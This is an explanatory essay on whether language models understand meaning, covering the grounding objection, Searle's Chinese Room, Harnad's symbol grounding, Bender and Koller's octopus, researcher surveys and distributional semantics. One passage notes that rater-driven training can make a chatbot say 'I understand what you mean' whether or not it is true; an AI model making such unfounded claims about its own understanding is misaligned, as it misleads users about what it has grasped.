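# Do language models understand meaning? The grounding objection and how models should be described

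## What is being asked when someone says a model understands

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and their replies often include claims to understand the user. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these claims are true, and about what would make them true. The best-known reason for doubt, called the grounding objection, is that a program trained only on text has been exposed to words only alongside other words, so it has no link between those words and the things or intentions they stand for.

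Suppose a user uploads a report to a chatbot and writes, "The table is too long. Can you fix it?" The report contains two tables, a short one of staff and a long one of sales. The chatbot replies, "I understand what you mean," and deletes half the rows of the sales table. The user wanted smaller type, so that every row would fit on one page.

That reply contains several claims. One is the assumption that the words on the screen, both the chatbot's and the user's, mean something. Two more are implied. The first is that some pattern of numbers that arose in the model while it processed the request is about the sales table. The second is that the model grasps the topic, including what tables are for, what makes one too long, and how to fix it. The last claim, which is explicit, is that the model has worked out what this particular user wants.

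One of these claims can be true while another is false. The words in a railway timetable have meaning, but the timetable understands nothing. A typesetter with thirty years' experience can understand tables thoroughly and still misread a client's note. In the exchange above, only the claim about the user's wishes is plainly false, and that tells us little about the other claims, since people also misread one another's wishes.

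Much of the dispute over whether models understand comes from treating different claims as one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat linguistic meaning, internal representation and attitudes such as belief as separate topics. They describe the disputes as "starkly polarized" and trace this partly to authors using "understanding" in different ways. Unstated assumptions also contribute. Someone who thinks a name refers through a chain of earlier uses will ask where the training text came from, while someone who thinks meaning needs perception will ask whether the system has sensory input, such as a camera. They can disagree about what would count as evidence even when they are looking at the same model.

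### How a language model is made

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and need not make sense on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The network's layers change the embedding based on the surrounding text. The embedding of "bat" may begin with features related to both the animal and sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

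The main stage of training, pretraining, consists of prediction. For each position in a text the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that the right token becomes more probable in that context. It does this over a collection of websites, books, articles and code that often runs to trillions of words. To write something new, the finished model predicts a token, appends it and predicts again.

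Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Its abilities can be hard to elicit. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that the probabilities a base model assigns separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, yet base models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked.

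Developers therefore train the model further. They show it examples of requests with good responses, then have people rank or label its outputs and adjust it towards the ones those people prefer. Many recent models also learn to produce intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer. A chatbot's "I understand what you mean" is a product of this later training. If raters like the phrase, the model will produce it more often, whether or not it is true.

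How a model was trained does not by itself settle whether it understands. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model built this way only predicts tokens and so cannot understand anything. This inference ignores the later training and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Millière and Buckner are just as wary of inferring real competence from good performance, because a model can pass a test by exploiting superficial patterns that happen to go with the right answers.

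Some models, such as GPT-3, learned only from text, and are called "text-only models" below. Others learn from images too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes one method, in which a model receives pairs of images and captions and learns to predict whether a given pair occurred in the training data. As a result, the model places a picture and a fitting description close together in a single embedding space. Many of today's most powerful models convert images, audio or video into tokens and process them alongside words.

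A model can also run as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt. Such an agent consists of a language model and a "harness", ordinary computer code that assembles the prompts, calls external tools and feeds the results back. If asked to fix the table, an agent could change the type size, render the page, check whether the last three rows still spill over and try again if they do. The textbook, like most people, uses "language model" loosely to include systems that handle images and tool commands as well as text-only ones. An argument about what a system can learn from text alone may therefore be sound but not apply to the product someone is using.

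### Form, standing meaning, reference and intent

The user's sentence, "The table is too long," illustrates four terms. Its form is the 22 characters on the screen, or the sounds if the user speaks, which anyone can observe without knowing English. Its standing meaning is what it means in English whenever someone uses it, roughly that a certain table is longer than suits some purpose. ("Table" has more than one standing meaning, and a furniture dealer could write the same sentence about a piece of oak.) Reference is the relation between words and what they are about, here between "the table" and the grid of sales figures. Communicative intent is what the speaker wants to convey or bring about on a particular occasion. This user wants smaller type, which is not part of the sentence's standing meaning.

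The chatbot in the example acted on the right table but got the user's intent wrong. It could also have made the opposite mistake, shrinking the type as the user wanted but in the staff table.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) brought the distinction between form and meaning into the current debate. It argues that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...", and illustrates this with a story about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intent, which is only one possible definition. A reader could accept its conclusion about intent and still think that a text-only model learns much of standing meaning, or that the model's words refer.

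### Five senses of grounding

"Grounding" is a more slippery word than "meaning", because researchers use it for quite different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière, both philosophers, distinguish five.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city itself |
| Sensorimotor | A word and perception or bodily action | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the movement of kicking, the sound of the ball |
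| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
| Communicative, or conversational | One speaker's interpretation and another's | A listener asks for a garbled sentence again before the talk goes on |
| Epistemic | Language and a store of recorded information | MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a base of rules and facts to suggest which blood infection fitted a patient's symptoms |

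The differences matter in practice. A chatbot that retrieves documents from a database before it answers has epistemic grounding, so a vendor may fairly call it "grounded", but that does not settle whether its words refer to anything. If the chatbot in the example had asked, "Smaller type or fewer rows?", that would have been conversational grounding, and the user would have kept the rows whether or not the chatbot's words refer to anything.

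Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that referential grounding is the basic kind, because only it connects a representation to the thing it represents. The other four kinds connect representations to other representations. Sensorimotor grounding ties the representation of a word to representations of sights and movements, but it doesn't explain how those come to be about the world. Relational grounding ties words to words, but indefinitely many networks of words could be equally coherent, and the relations between words don't determine which network fits our world. Conversational grounding relies on what the two speakers' words and thoughts already mean. Epistemic grounding relies on a knowledge base whose entries need a meaning of their own.

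The argument works if the question is how a word or an internal state comes to be about something. It has less force against a critic who asks, for example, whether a system that has never tasted anything can grasp the word "bitter", or whether it can have communicative intent. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think that grounded internal states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it.

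### What researchers and users believe

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. The 327 respondents each had at least two recent publications at the field's main venues, and made up about 5% of the researchers who met that criterion. Fifty-one per cent agreed that some generative model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and their guesses averaged 49%, so researchers were generally aware that the field was divided.

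Agreement rose to 67% for a model with access to images or other data besides text. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, which suggests that some researchers believe a model can learn something from text that a written test cannot detect. Agreement about text-only models also varied by region, from 61% of respondents in the United States to 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only about 35% of the members of the field's professional association, so the even split may partly reflect who answered.

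Two features of the question limit what we can conclude from the 51%. It was about what some model could do in principle, not about the models of 2022. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. Many respondents complained about this, though no more than 5% called any of the questions ill-posed. The split probably reflects disagreement about the word as well as about models.

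A newer survey seems to show opinion moving. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Respondents marked which of thirteen criteria of intelligence they thought current systems lacked, and 36 per cent marked language understanding. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022.

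However, we can't assume that the other 64% are believers, because 47% of the same respondents did not mark embodiment as lacking, and nobody thinks ChatGPT has a body. An unmarked box may mean doubt, haste or a reluctance to say what systems cannot do. The two surveys also had different populations and questions. Only 29% of respondents to the newer survey agreed that current systems are intelligent, which shows that few of them inferred intelligence from skill with language.

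Language scientists have continued this debate in a set of papers for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. *Large language models have learned to use language*, whose title states its position, reports an experiment in which people rated the meaningfulness of sentences written by other participants and by GPT-5. The ratings did not reliably differ. This is evidence that readers find the model's words meaningful, the least contested of the claims contained in "I understand." *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) goes further, siding with Lupyan against Murphy and colleagues and Bolhuis and colleagues. It calls it hard to maintain that frontier models "do not understand language at all", but allows that they may understand it differently from humans.

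Members of the public answer yet another question, about how the model behaves towards them. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American users of language models, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. Forty per cent said that the model they use most acts as if it understands them at least some of the time, which a person can say while believing that the model understands nothing.

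Many people also misunderstand how language models work. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and Punya Mishra reanalysed the results in the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% said that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. The puzzle about understanding arises because the model composes sentences that nobody wrote. If it followed a script, there would be little to argue about, since a person would have written each sentence and meant something by it.

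Many people interviewed in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, by the research centre CNTI, used the words "know", "understand" or "think" to describe chatbots. CNTI's explanation is that they had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they fell back on the language of human thought. CNTI adds that these words do not accurately describe how chatbots arrive at answers, but specialists still disagree about whether that is true, at least for "understand".

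## The grounding objection, premise by premise

The grounding objection is older than language models. Its most famous version dates from 1980 and concerned programs that followed handwritten rules. Forty years later, Bender and Koller adapted the idea to systems that learn from text. Its defenders disagree about what would enable a machine to understand meaning. One holds that no machine could understand merely by running a program, whatever its inputs. Others think that pictures, actions or conversation could supply what text leaves out.

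### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, as a person would. The story doesn't say so, but the program contains a stock description of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, and that it also explains how people understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, calls this position "strong AI" and rejects both claims. He accepts the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

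Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching characters by shape and handing certain ones back. He doesn't know that the batches are a background script, a story and some questions, that the characters he hands back are answers, or that the rules are a program. In time, people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

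Searle argues that a program manipulates symbols by their shape. In the room, he does everything the program does and still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding, and that a better program wouldn't be enough either, because a person could also follow it without understanding Chinese.

One reply Searle discusses, the systems reply, holds that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. A defender might say that the man's head now holds two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers,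 while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too, since at some level of description it also runs programs.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because a system can have a property that whatever contains it lacks. A laptop whose own arithmetic is sound can emulate an old pocket calculator that gets some divisions wrong. In the same way, the man could contain a system that understands Chinese without understanding any himself. Searle would say that nothing in the Chinese system could amount to understanding, but that is what the thought experiment was supposed to establish. He is right, however, that nobody can show that the system understands just by pointing to its good answers, since the dispute is about whether good answers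 are enough.

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it perceives and acts. Searle first answers that this concedes that thinking is not only symbol manipulation, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by their shapes. A current model that receives a photograph as a series of tokens is in much the same position, so if Searle is right, the photograph brings it no closer to understanding.

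Searle accepts that a machine could think. He considers brains to be machines, and he holds that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too. But he denies that running a program is enough. He argues that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of thought to produce a mind, since nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk. This comparison works only if understanding is more like milk than like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role rather than its material, think arithmetic is the better comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies functionalism as the view Searle wanted to refute. Better training data wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about what minds are.

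### The dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepts Searle's conclusion about programs and asks what else a system would need for its symbols to mean something to the system itself. The words in a book have meaning only because readers supply it. Harnad calls this meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each character is defined by other characters, so you can keep looking them up without learning what any of them means. This is very difficult if you already speak another language, though codebreakers and scholars of ancient scripts manage something similar because they have a first language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible if Chinese is to be your first language, and that a purely symbolic system is in this second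 position.

A text-only model seems to face the grounding problem too, but Harnad's 1990 argument doesn't apply to it directly. By "symbol system" Harnad meant something that manipulates tokens according to explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens. He held that neural networks don't fit this definition, and proposed them as part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, but the worry about their data still applies, because a learner that encounters words only alongside other words has no obvious way to connect them to what they refer to.

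Harnad's solution begins with the senses. A network learns to detect horses by the features of retinal images that distinguish them from donkeys and everything else, and the name "horse" is attached to this detector. Once a learner has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" from a description alone. Harnad warns that connecting a camera to a finished symbol system would not be enough, because most of the problem is picking out the things in the world that the symbols refer to. Still, he thinks the right connection to the world would give symbols a meaning of their own, which Searle denies.

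### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller's paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter argument, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. The paper shifts Searle's objection from running a program to learning a language. Their version is also easier to test, because they predict that a system with only form to learn from would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, whereas Searle allows that the room's answers could be perfect.

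Their definitions are exact. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents. Meaning is the relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which contains every pair (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to retrieve i given e. Standing meaning has a relation of its own,

C ⊆ E × S,

which pairs expressions with their standing meanings s in a language such as English. Bender and Koller take no view on what standing meanings are, except that they must have interpretations, for instance a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Both relations therefore connect language with something outside it.

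A listener uses C to reach M. In the request about the sales report, the sentence "The table is too long" is e, its standing meaning is s, and the user's wish for smaller type is i. A listener who knows English can get from e to s, but then needs knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker, sometimes a lot of both, to get from s to i. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and the person has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

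Bender and Koller argue that form gives a learner too little information to learn either relation. The claim about C is much bolder, because it implies that someone could study everything ever written in English and have no way to learn the standing meaning of "bachelor". The claim about the other relation is easier to believe, since it implies that no amount of old text reveals what a particular user wants done with a particular table.

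### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Since O has never seen the things they discuss, it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

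O's replies work at first because A and B have mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days. Such talk is largely social, so the replies only need to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't try the design. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. If she is, it's because she assumes that somebody meant something by the reply, and finds a meaning for it herself.

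Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller say O would fail the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation) at this point if A survived long enough to notice.

In December 2019, Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a text-only model. Its answers included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. They then asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number, but none gave eight. Bender and Koller judged such sums to be beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

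These results are now out of date. GPT-3, which came out in the same year as their paper and had also learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers almost without error, which counts against the prediction. Chatbots today usually answer the bear question with the standard advice (don't run, back away slowly, make yourself look large) and can suggest a use for the sticks, but they have had other training as well, so their success doesn't show what text alone can teach.

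*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a teaching exercise, asks students where the prediction went wrong. Part of the answer may be Bender and Koller's claim that, because people always have new things to say, the octopus O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". A learner can also discover a rule that produces the pairs, and the rule for addition is much shorter than a list of sums. The exercise appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to narrow down the practically endless theories the octopus could otherwise have about what the two humans were discussing. The octopus might then settle on the theory that they live among solid objects that fall, float and break. It is harder to say whether it could also work out which objects those are.

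The story may also not work as a test. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, point out that failing to pass for B wouldn't show that O understands nothing, since people can fail such tests too. Few people could explain by telegraph how to improvise a weapon against a bear. They add that nobody has proved that there is a situation in which O must fail. Following Sahlgren and Carlsson, they suggest that a model could learn from the web how to fend off a bear with a stick.

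Bender and Koller answer the appeal to the web by saying that the quantity of form makes no difference, however long the octopus listens. But a model's training text differs from two castaways' small talk in content as well as quantity. It includes survival handbooks, accident reports and encyclopaedia articles about bears, whose writers were trying to tell strangers what bears do.

### Java without execution, photographs without captions

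The octopus has to learn a language and also solve practical problems. Bender and Koller offer two narrower cases that isolate the learning.

The first example concerns Java, a programming language. It defines a program's meaning as a function from inputs to outputs, which avoids difficulties about speakers and context. A hypothetical model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It is given only the code, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Someone then gives the model a program and asks what the program outputs.

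In the other case, the model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing links the text to the photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping, and the right answer is a number. If the question is what Kim meant when she saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", the right answer is a region of the photograph.

Bender and Koller themselves call these tests "ridiculous". Their point is that the tests are unfair because of what the training data leave out, and that a system which had learned the meaning of Java or English could pass them. Researchers have since run experiments close to both cases, so this part of the argument no longer rests on intuition alone.

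The paper also makes several concessions, and they matter more than they seem to. Colleagues had pointed out that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, short programs that check other programs. A line such as

assertEquals(8, add(3, 5))

records that the function "add", given 3 and 5, should return 8. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. It isn't clear why the developer would have to. The line is ordinary text, and a model that has picked up what "add" does will predict the 8 better than one that hasn't.

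They make a similar concession about data sets for natural language inference. These contain pairs of sentences with labels such as "entailed", which means that the second sentence follows from the first. One could say that a system trained on such data finds the relation without understanding the sentences. They write that one could also say the labels provide a signal "that goes beyond pure form". If so, text can carry more than form, since the labels are themselves words. The web has plenty of comparable material, including answer keys, glossaries and picture captions.

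Unsupervised machine translation worried them more. Researchers had built translation systems from models that saw text in each of two languages but no translations between them. Bender and Koller admit that if these became as accurate as systems trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their thesis. They respond that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. That position is coherent, but if every success on a task counts as proof that the task didn't need meaning, no performance could count against the argument, and it no longer makes a testable prediction.

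### The argument in six lines

With the stories removed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language, either communicative intents or standing meanings that one can test against the world.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. A language model learns from form alone.
4. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the connections in premise 1.
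5. So a language model doesn't learn meaning (from 1, 3 and 4).
6. So a language model doesn't understand language (from 2 and 5).

The conclusions follow if the premises are true. Critics have rejected every one of the premises.

| Premise | Who rejects it | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meaning connects words with something outside language | People who think that part of a word's meaning is its conceptual role | A model can learn from text which inferences a word supports |
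| 2. Understanding is recovering the intent | People who separate knowing a language from reading a speaker's mind | A stranger understands the sentence "The table is too long" without knowing what its writer wants done |
| 3. The model learns from form alone | People who point to how developers train current systems | Ratings, images and the results of running code all enter the training |
| 4. Form doesn't contain enough information | People who think that text preserves much of the structure of the world | Unit tests record what programs do, and a preference for simple hypotheses rules out most alternatives |

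Externalists can accept all six lines and still say that a model's words refer to things. On their view, a word can refer to something because of its history in a community, whatever its user has learned.

The replies to Searle do not fit this list well. The systems reply has no counterpart, because the octopus is already the whole system. The robot reply proposes building a system for which premise 3 is false. Searle thought this useless, but Bender and Koller call work on training models with images or interaction "an exciting avenue of research". They expect a system to learn meaning to the extent that its data represent communicative intent.

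They also cite research on children to support premise 4. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. These studies are weak evidence about language models, since a method that fails for a toddler may work for a system that reads trillions of words. Television also supplies pictures along with the words, so if the studies apply to models at all, they suggest that adding images may not help much without someone to interact with.

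### Systems trained on more than text

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. This makes premise 3 true by definition, but it leaves open how many of the systems people use are language models in this sense. The same question arises for the better-known phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, used the phrase for a language model, which it described as a system that stitches linguistic forms together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

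People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for almost any doubt about AI. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a long critical post, counts at least seven distinct claims under the label and objects that lumping them together has kept anyone from refuting them. Margaret Mitchell, who helped coin the phrase, has narrowed it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that she makes clear in a March 2026 post that whole AI systems don't count as stochastic parrots. *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell 2026) says the phrase was meant to name a mistake in reasoning: people associate fluent language with intelligence, models produce fluent language, and so people conclude that models are intelligent. That reasoning is mistaken, but its conclusion could still be true. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that people humanise AI too readily but doubts that the phrase was coined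 to warn of this, although the 2021 paper gives such a warning in the paragraph after it introduces the phrase.

Human judgement is one thing current systems get in training that GPT-2 did not. When raters compare two replies to the same request, their choice gives some information about which reply did what the request was for. Bender and Koller themselves mention dialogues marked for success as a possible source of grounding. The information is limited, though, because the rater usually didn't write the request and has to guess the intent too.

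Captioned images provide the link between text and picture that was missing from the photograph case. A model trained on them can learn to count jumping dogs, so the premise that it learns from form alone is false. Developers also now have models write programs, run the programs against tests, and adjust the weights to make successful programs more likely. This training provides the compilers, inputs and outputs that the Java case excluded. Bender and Koller's argument about programming languages therefore no longer applies to models trained this way, even if their argument about English still does.

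Agents go further, since they act and then receive the consequences. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the industry, observes in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that companies sell agents less as systems that know things than as systems that build things, and he calls this a more complex challenge for critics. He extends the parrot metaphor to a flock. In a later newsletter, *On Flocks*, he admits doubts about that extension after reading Mitchell's post.

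A defender of the grounding objection can reply that little has changed, because the feedback an agent receives is still mostly text. When it asks for a missing file, it gets the words "No such file or directory", and when a test fails, it gets the word "FAILED". To the model these are more tokens, just as the camera's signals were more squiggles to Searle inside the robot.

The reply is correct that the medium is text, but it overlooks where the text comes from. An old forum post containing the words "No such file or directory" shows how people write about missing files. When the agent's own command returns the same words, it does so because a particular file is missing now, and running the command again would give a different result if someone restored the file. If grounding requires a causal connection with things, the agent has one, but only with things its tools can reach. If Searle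 is right, no such connection would help. The timing of the feedback also matters, because during training it can change the model's weights, while in ordinary use it typically only adds to the text the model is working on and leaves the weights unchanged.

It is not known whether acting improves an agent's grasp of language. In a survey of evidence on the cognition of agents, van Duijn and colleagues list no behavioural studies of linguistic understanding in agents at work, and no studies of the agents' internal states.

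### Recent defences

Two defences from the end of 2025 don't depend on the claim that models see nothing but strings of text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They represent a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and write Pred(W) for the collection of all such sets. A person with a question can consult something that people have written and interpret it:

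H → C → Pred(W).

Here H stands for the person's situation and C for human-written content. A person who asks a model takes a longer route:

H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W).

The person writes a prompt, which becomes tokens (C′). A trained model (a member of G) turns the tokens into an output (O), which the person interprets. On both routes, a human derives the propositions from the text.

The framework also gives a definition of hallucination. For a situation h, let P_human(h) be the propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) the propositions that a reader draws from the model's output. The output is sound if

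P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and any proposition outside P_human(h) is a hallucination. A lucky guess is therefore a hallucination even if it is true, while an error that reliable sources share is not. Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder to guarantee. If someone in Oslo and someone in Sydney both type "Is it summer?", the model receives the same prompt from each, and the only safe answers are those with good support in both places.

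In the diagram, people have one more arrow, H → W, which stands for direct experience of the world, and the model has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that whatever competence models show derives from content that people had already grounded. The diagram expresses this view clearly but can't prove it, because its authors drew the model without that arrow. The diagram also doesn't fit agents well. C contains what people have written, but when an agent runs a program, the number it gets back may be one that nobody has ever written down.

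Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees that models lack grounding but argues that the experience arrow understates what grounding requires. A learner must find out by trial, error and correction how to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as which mushrooms to pick and which to leave, rather than just receive inputs and name them. Harnad calls this direct grounding. Once a learner has grounded enough words this way, it can learn the rest from definitions, which is indirect grounding.

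According to research on dictionaries, the smallest set of words from which all the others can be defined may number only about 1,000, mostly words that children learn early. This improves on the 1990 argument by adding an estimate of how many words must be grounded in experience before definitions can supply the rest. Harnad holds that language models don't have even those 1,000 words grounded. In his view, they cheat at the Turing test by drawing on an enormous store of text written by people whose words were grounded. A model can still teach a person new words, as a dictionary does, because the words in a definition need to be grounded only for the learner.

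Captioned photographs don't answer this version of the objection, since they give a model nothing to do. Harnad's standard is a robot whose speech and physical skills are both indistinguishable from a person's. Agents that work on computers are a harder case for him. In training they can learn by trial, error and correction what to do with files, functions and test suites. This resembles his account of direct grounding, except that it involves no eyes or hands. To exclude these agents, he needs a reason why a body matters beyond the correction. Bender and Koller don't require a body. They allow that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds, and one of their examples is a computer's file system. An agent that deletes the right file on request would then have some connection with what the word "file" is about, even if all it has learned about horses comes from books and pictures.

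## Distributional semantics: meaning from patterns of use

Distributional semantics is the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. It reveals a good deal about what words mean using only evidence from language, whereas the grounding objection starts from the idea that meaning connects words with something outside language. Today's language models grew out of this work. Whether the patterns it finds amount to meaning is a philosophical question, and the two linguists who began the work were more cautious about that question than many who now quote them.

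### Harris and Firth

The distributional hypothesis is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The American linguist Zellig Harris gave it its classic form in *Distributional Structure* (1954), where he defines a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, that is, all the arrangements of other words in which it occurs. He observes that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

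Harris compares "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two fit almost all the same sentences. The main exceptions are sentences that contain both, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" appears in some of the same contexts but not others. People rarely write that a lawyer has examined their eyes for twenty years, although it could be true of somebody. He considers how often such sentences occur, or whether speakers would offer "lawyer" to fill the blank, and both can be tested without asking anyone what the words mean.

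Harris says a linguist can't list all of a word's environments or fully define its meaning from them, and can only measure roughly how far two words differ. He wanted to describe the structure of language without relying on meaning. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022), a close reading of Harris and Firth, cites a historian's remark that calling Harris's approach "semantics" is a bit of an oxymoron.

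The field's motto comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" His example in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (Firth, 1957) is "ass", which often appears with "you silly" and "don't be such an". Firth called this habitual company collocation and thought it supplied one part of a word's meaning. A few lines later he warned readers not to confuse collocation with context, by which he meant the whole situation, including the people present, what they say and do, the objects around them and the effect of the words. One of his students studied buying and selling in Libyan markets this way, taking account of the traders' activities, attitudes and backgrounds as well as their words. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that language technology adopted Firth's slogan but Harris's outlook.

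### From counts to embeddings

Suppose a program counts how often "dog", "cat" and "car" occur near three other words in a small collection of texts. The numbers here are invented.

| | fed | parked | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| cat | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| car | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

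cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For "dog" and "cat", the numerator is 8×7 + 0×0 + 6×8 = 104. The arrows have lengths 10 and √113, or about 10.63, so the cosine is 104/106.3, about 0.98. For "dog" and "car", the numerator is only 6, so the cosine is 6/(10 × 9.06), about 0.07. With counts like these, a cosine of 1 means that two words have the same profile, and 0 means that they share no contexts. A word's overall frequency doesn't affect the cosine, because doubling every number in its row makes the arrow longer without changing its direction.

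The program has grouped "dog" with "cat" and apart from "car", though nobody gave it any information about animals or vehicles. "Dog" and "cat" need never occur in the same sentence for this to work. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that in real systems, too, words that never occur together can have very similar vectors.

However, the number doesn't show how two words are alike. Opposites often score high, since both "hot" and "cold" turn up near "water", "weather" and "tea". The table also ignores grammar. The 1 for "car" under "slept" probably comes from a sentence like "She slept in the car", but the table doesn't record who slept. "He fed the dog" and "He never fed the dog" add the same amount to the same cell. Adding columns for "barked" and "purred" would separate dogs from cats, but those columns would still only count which words appear together.

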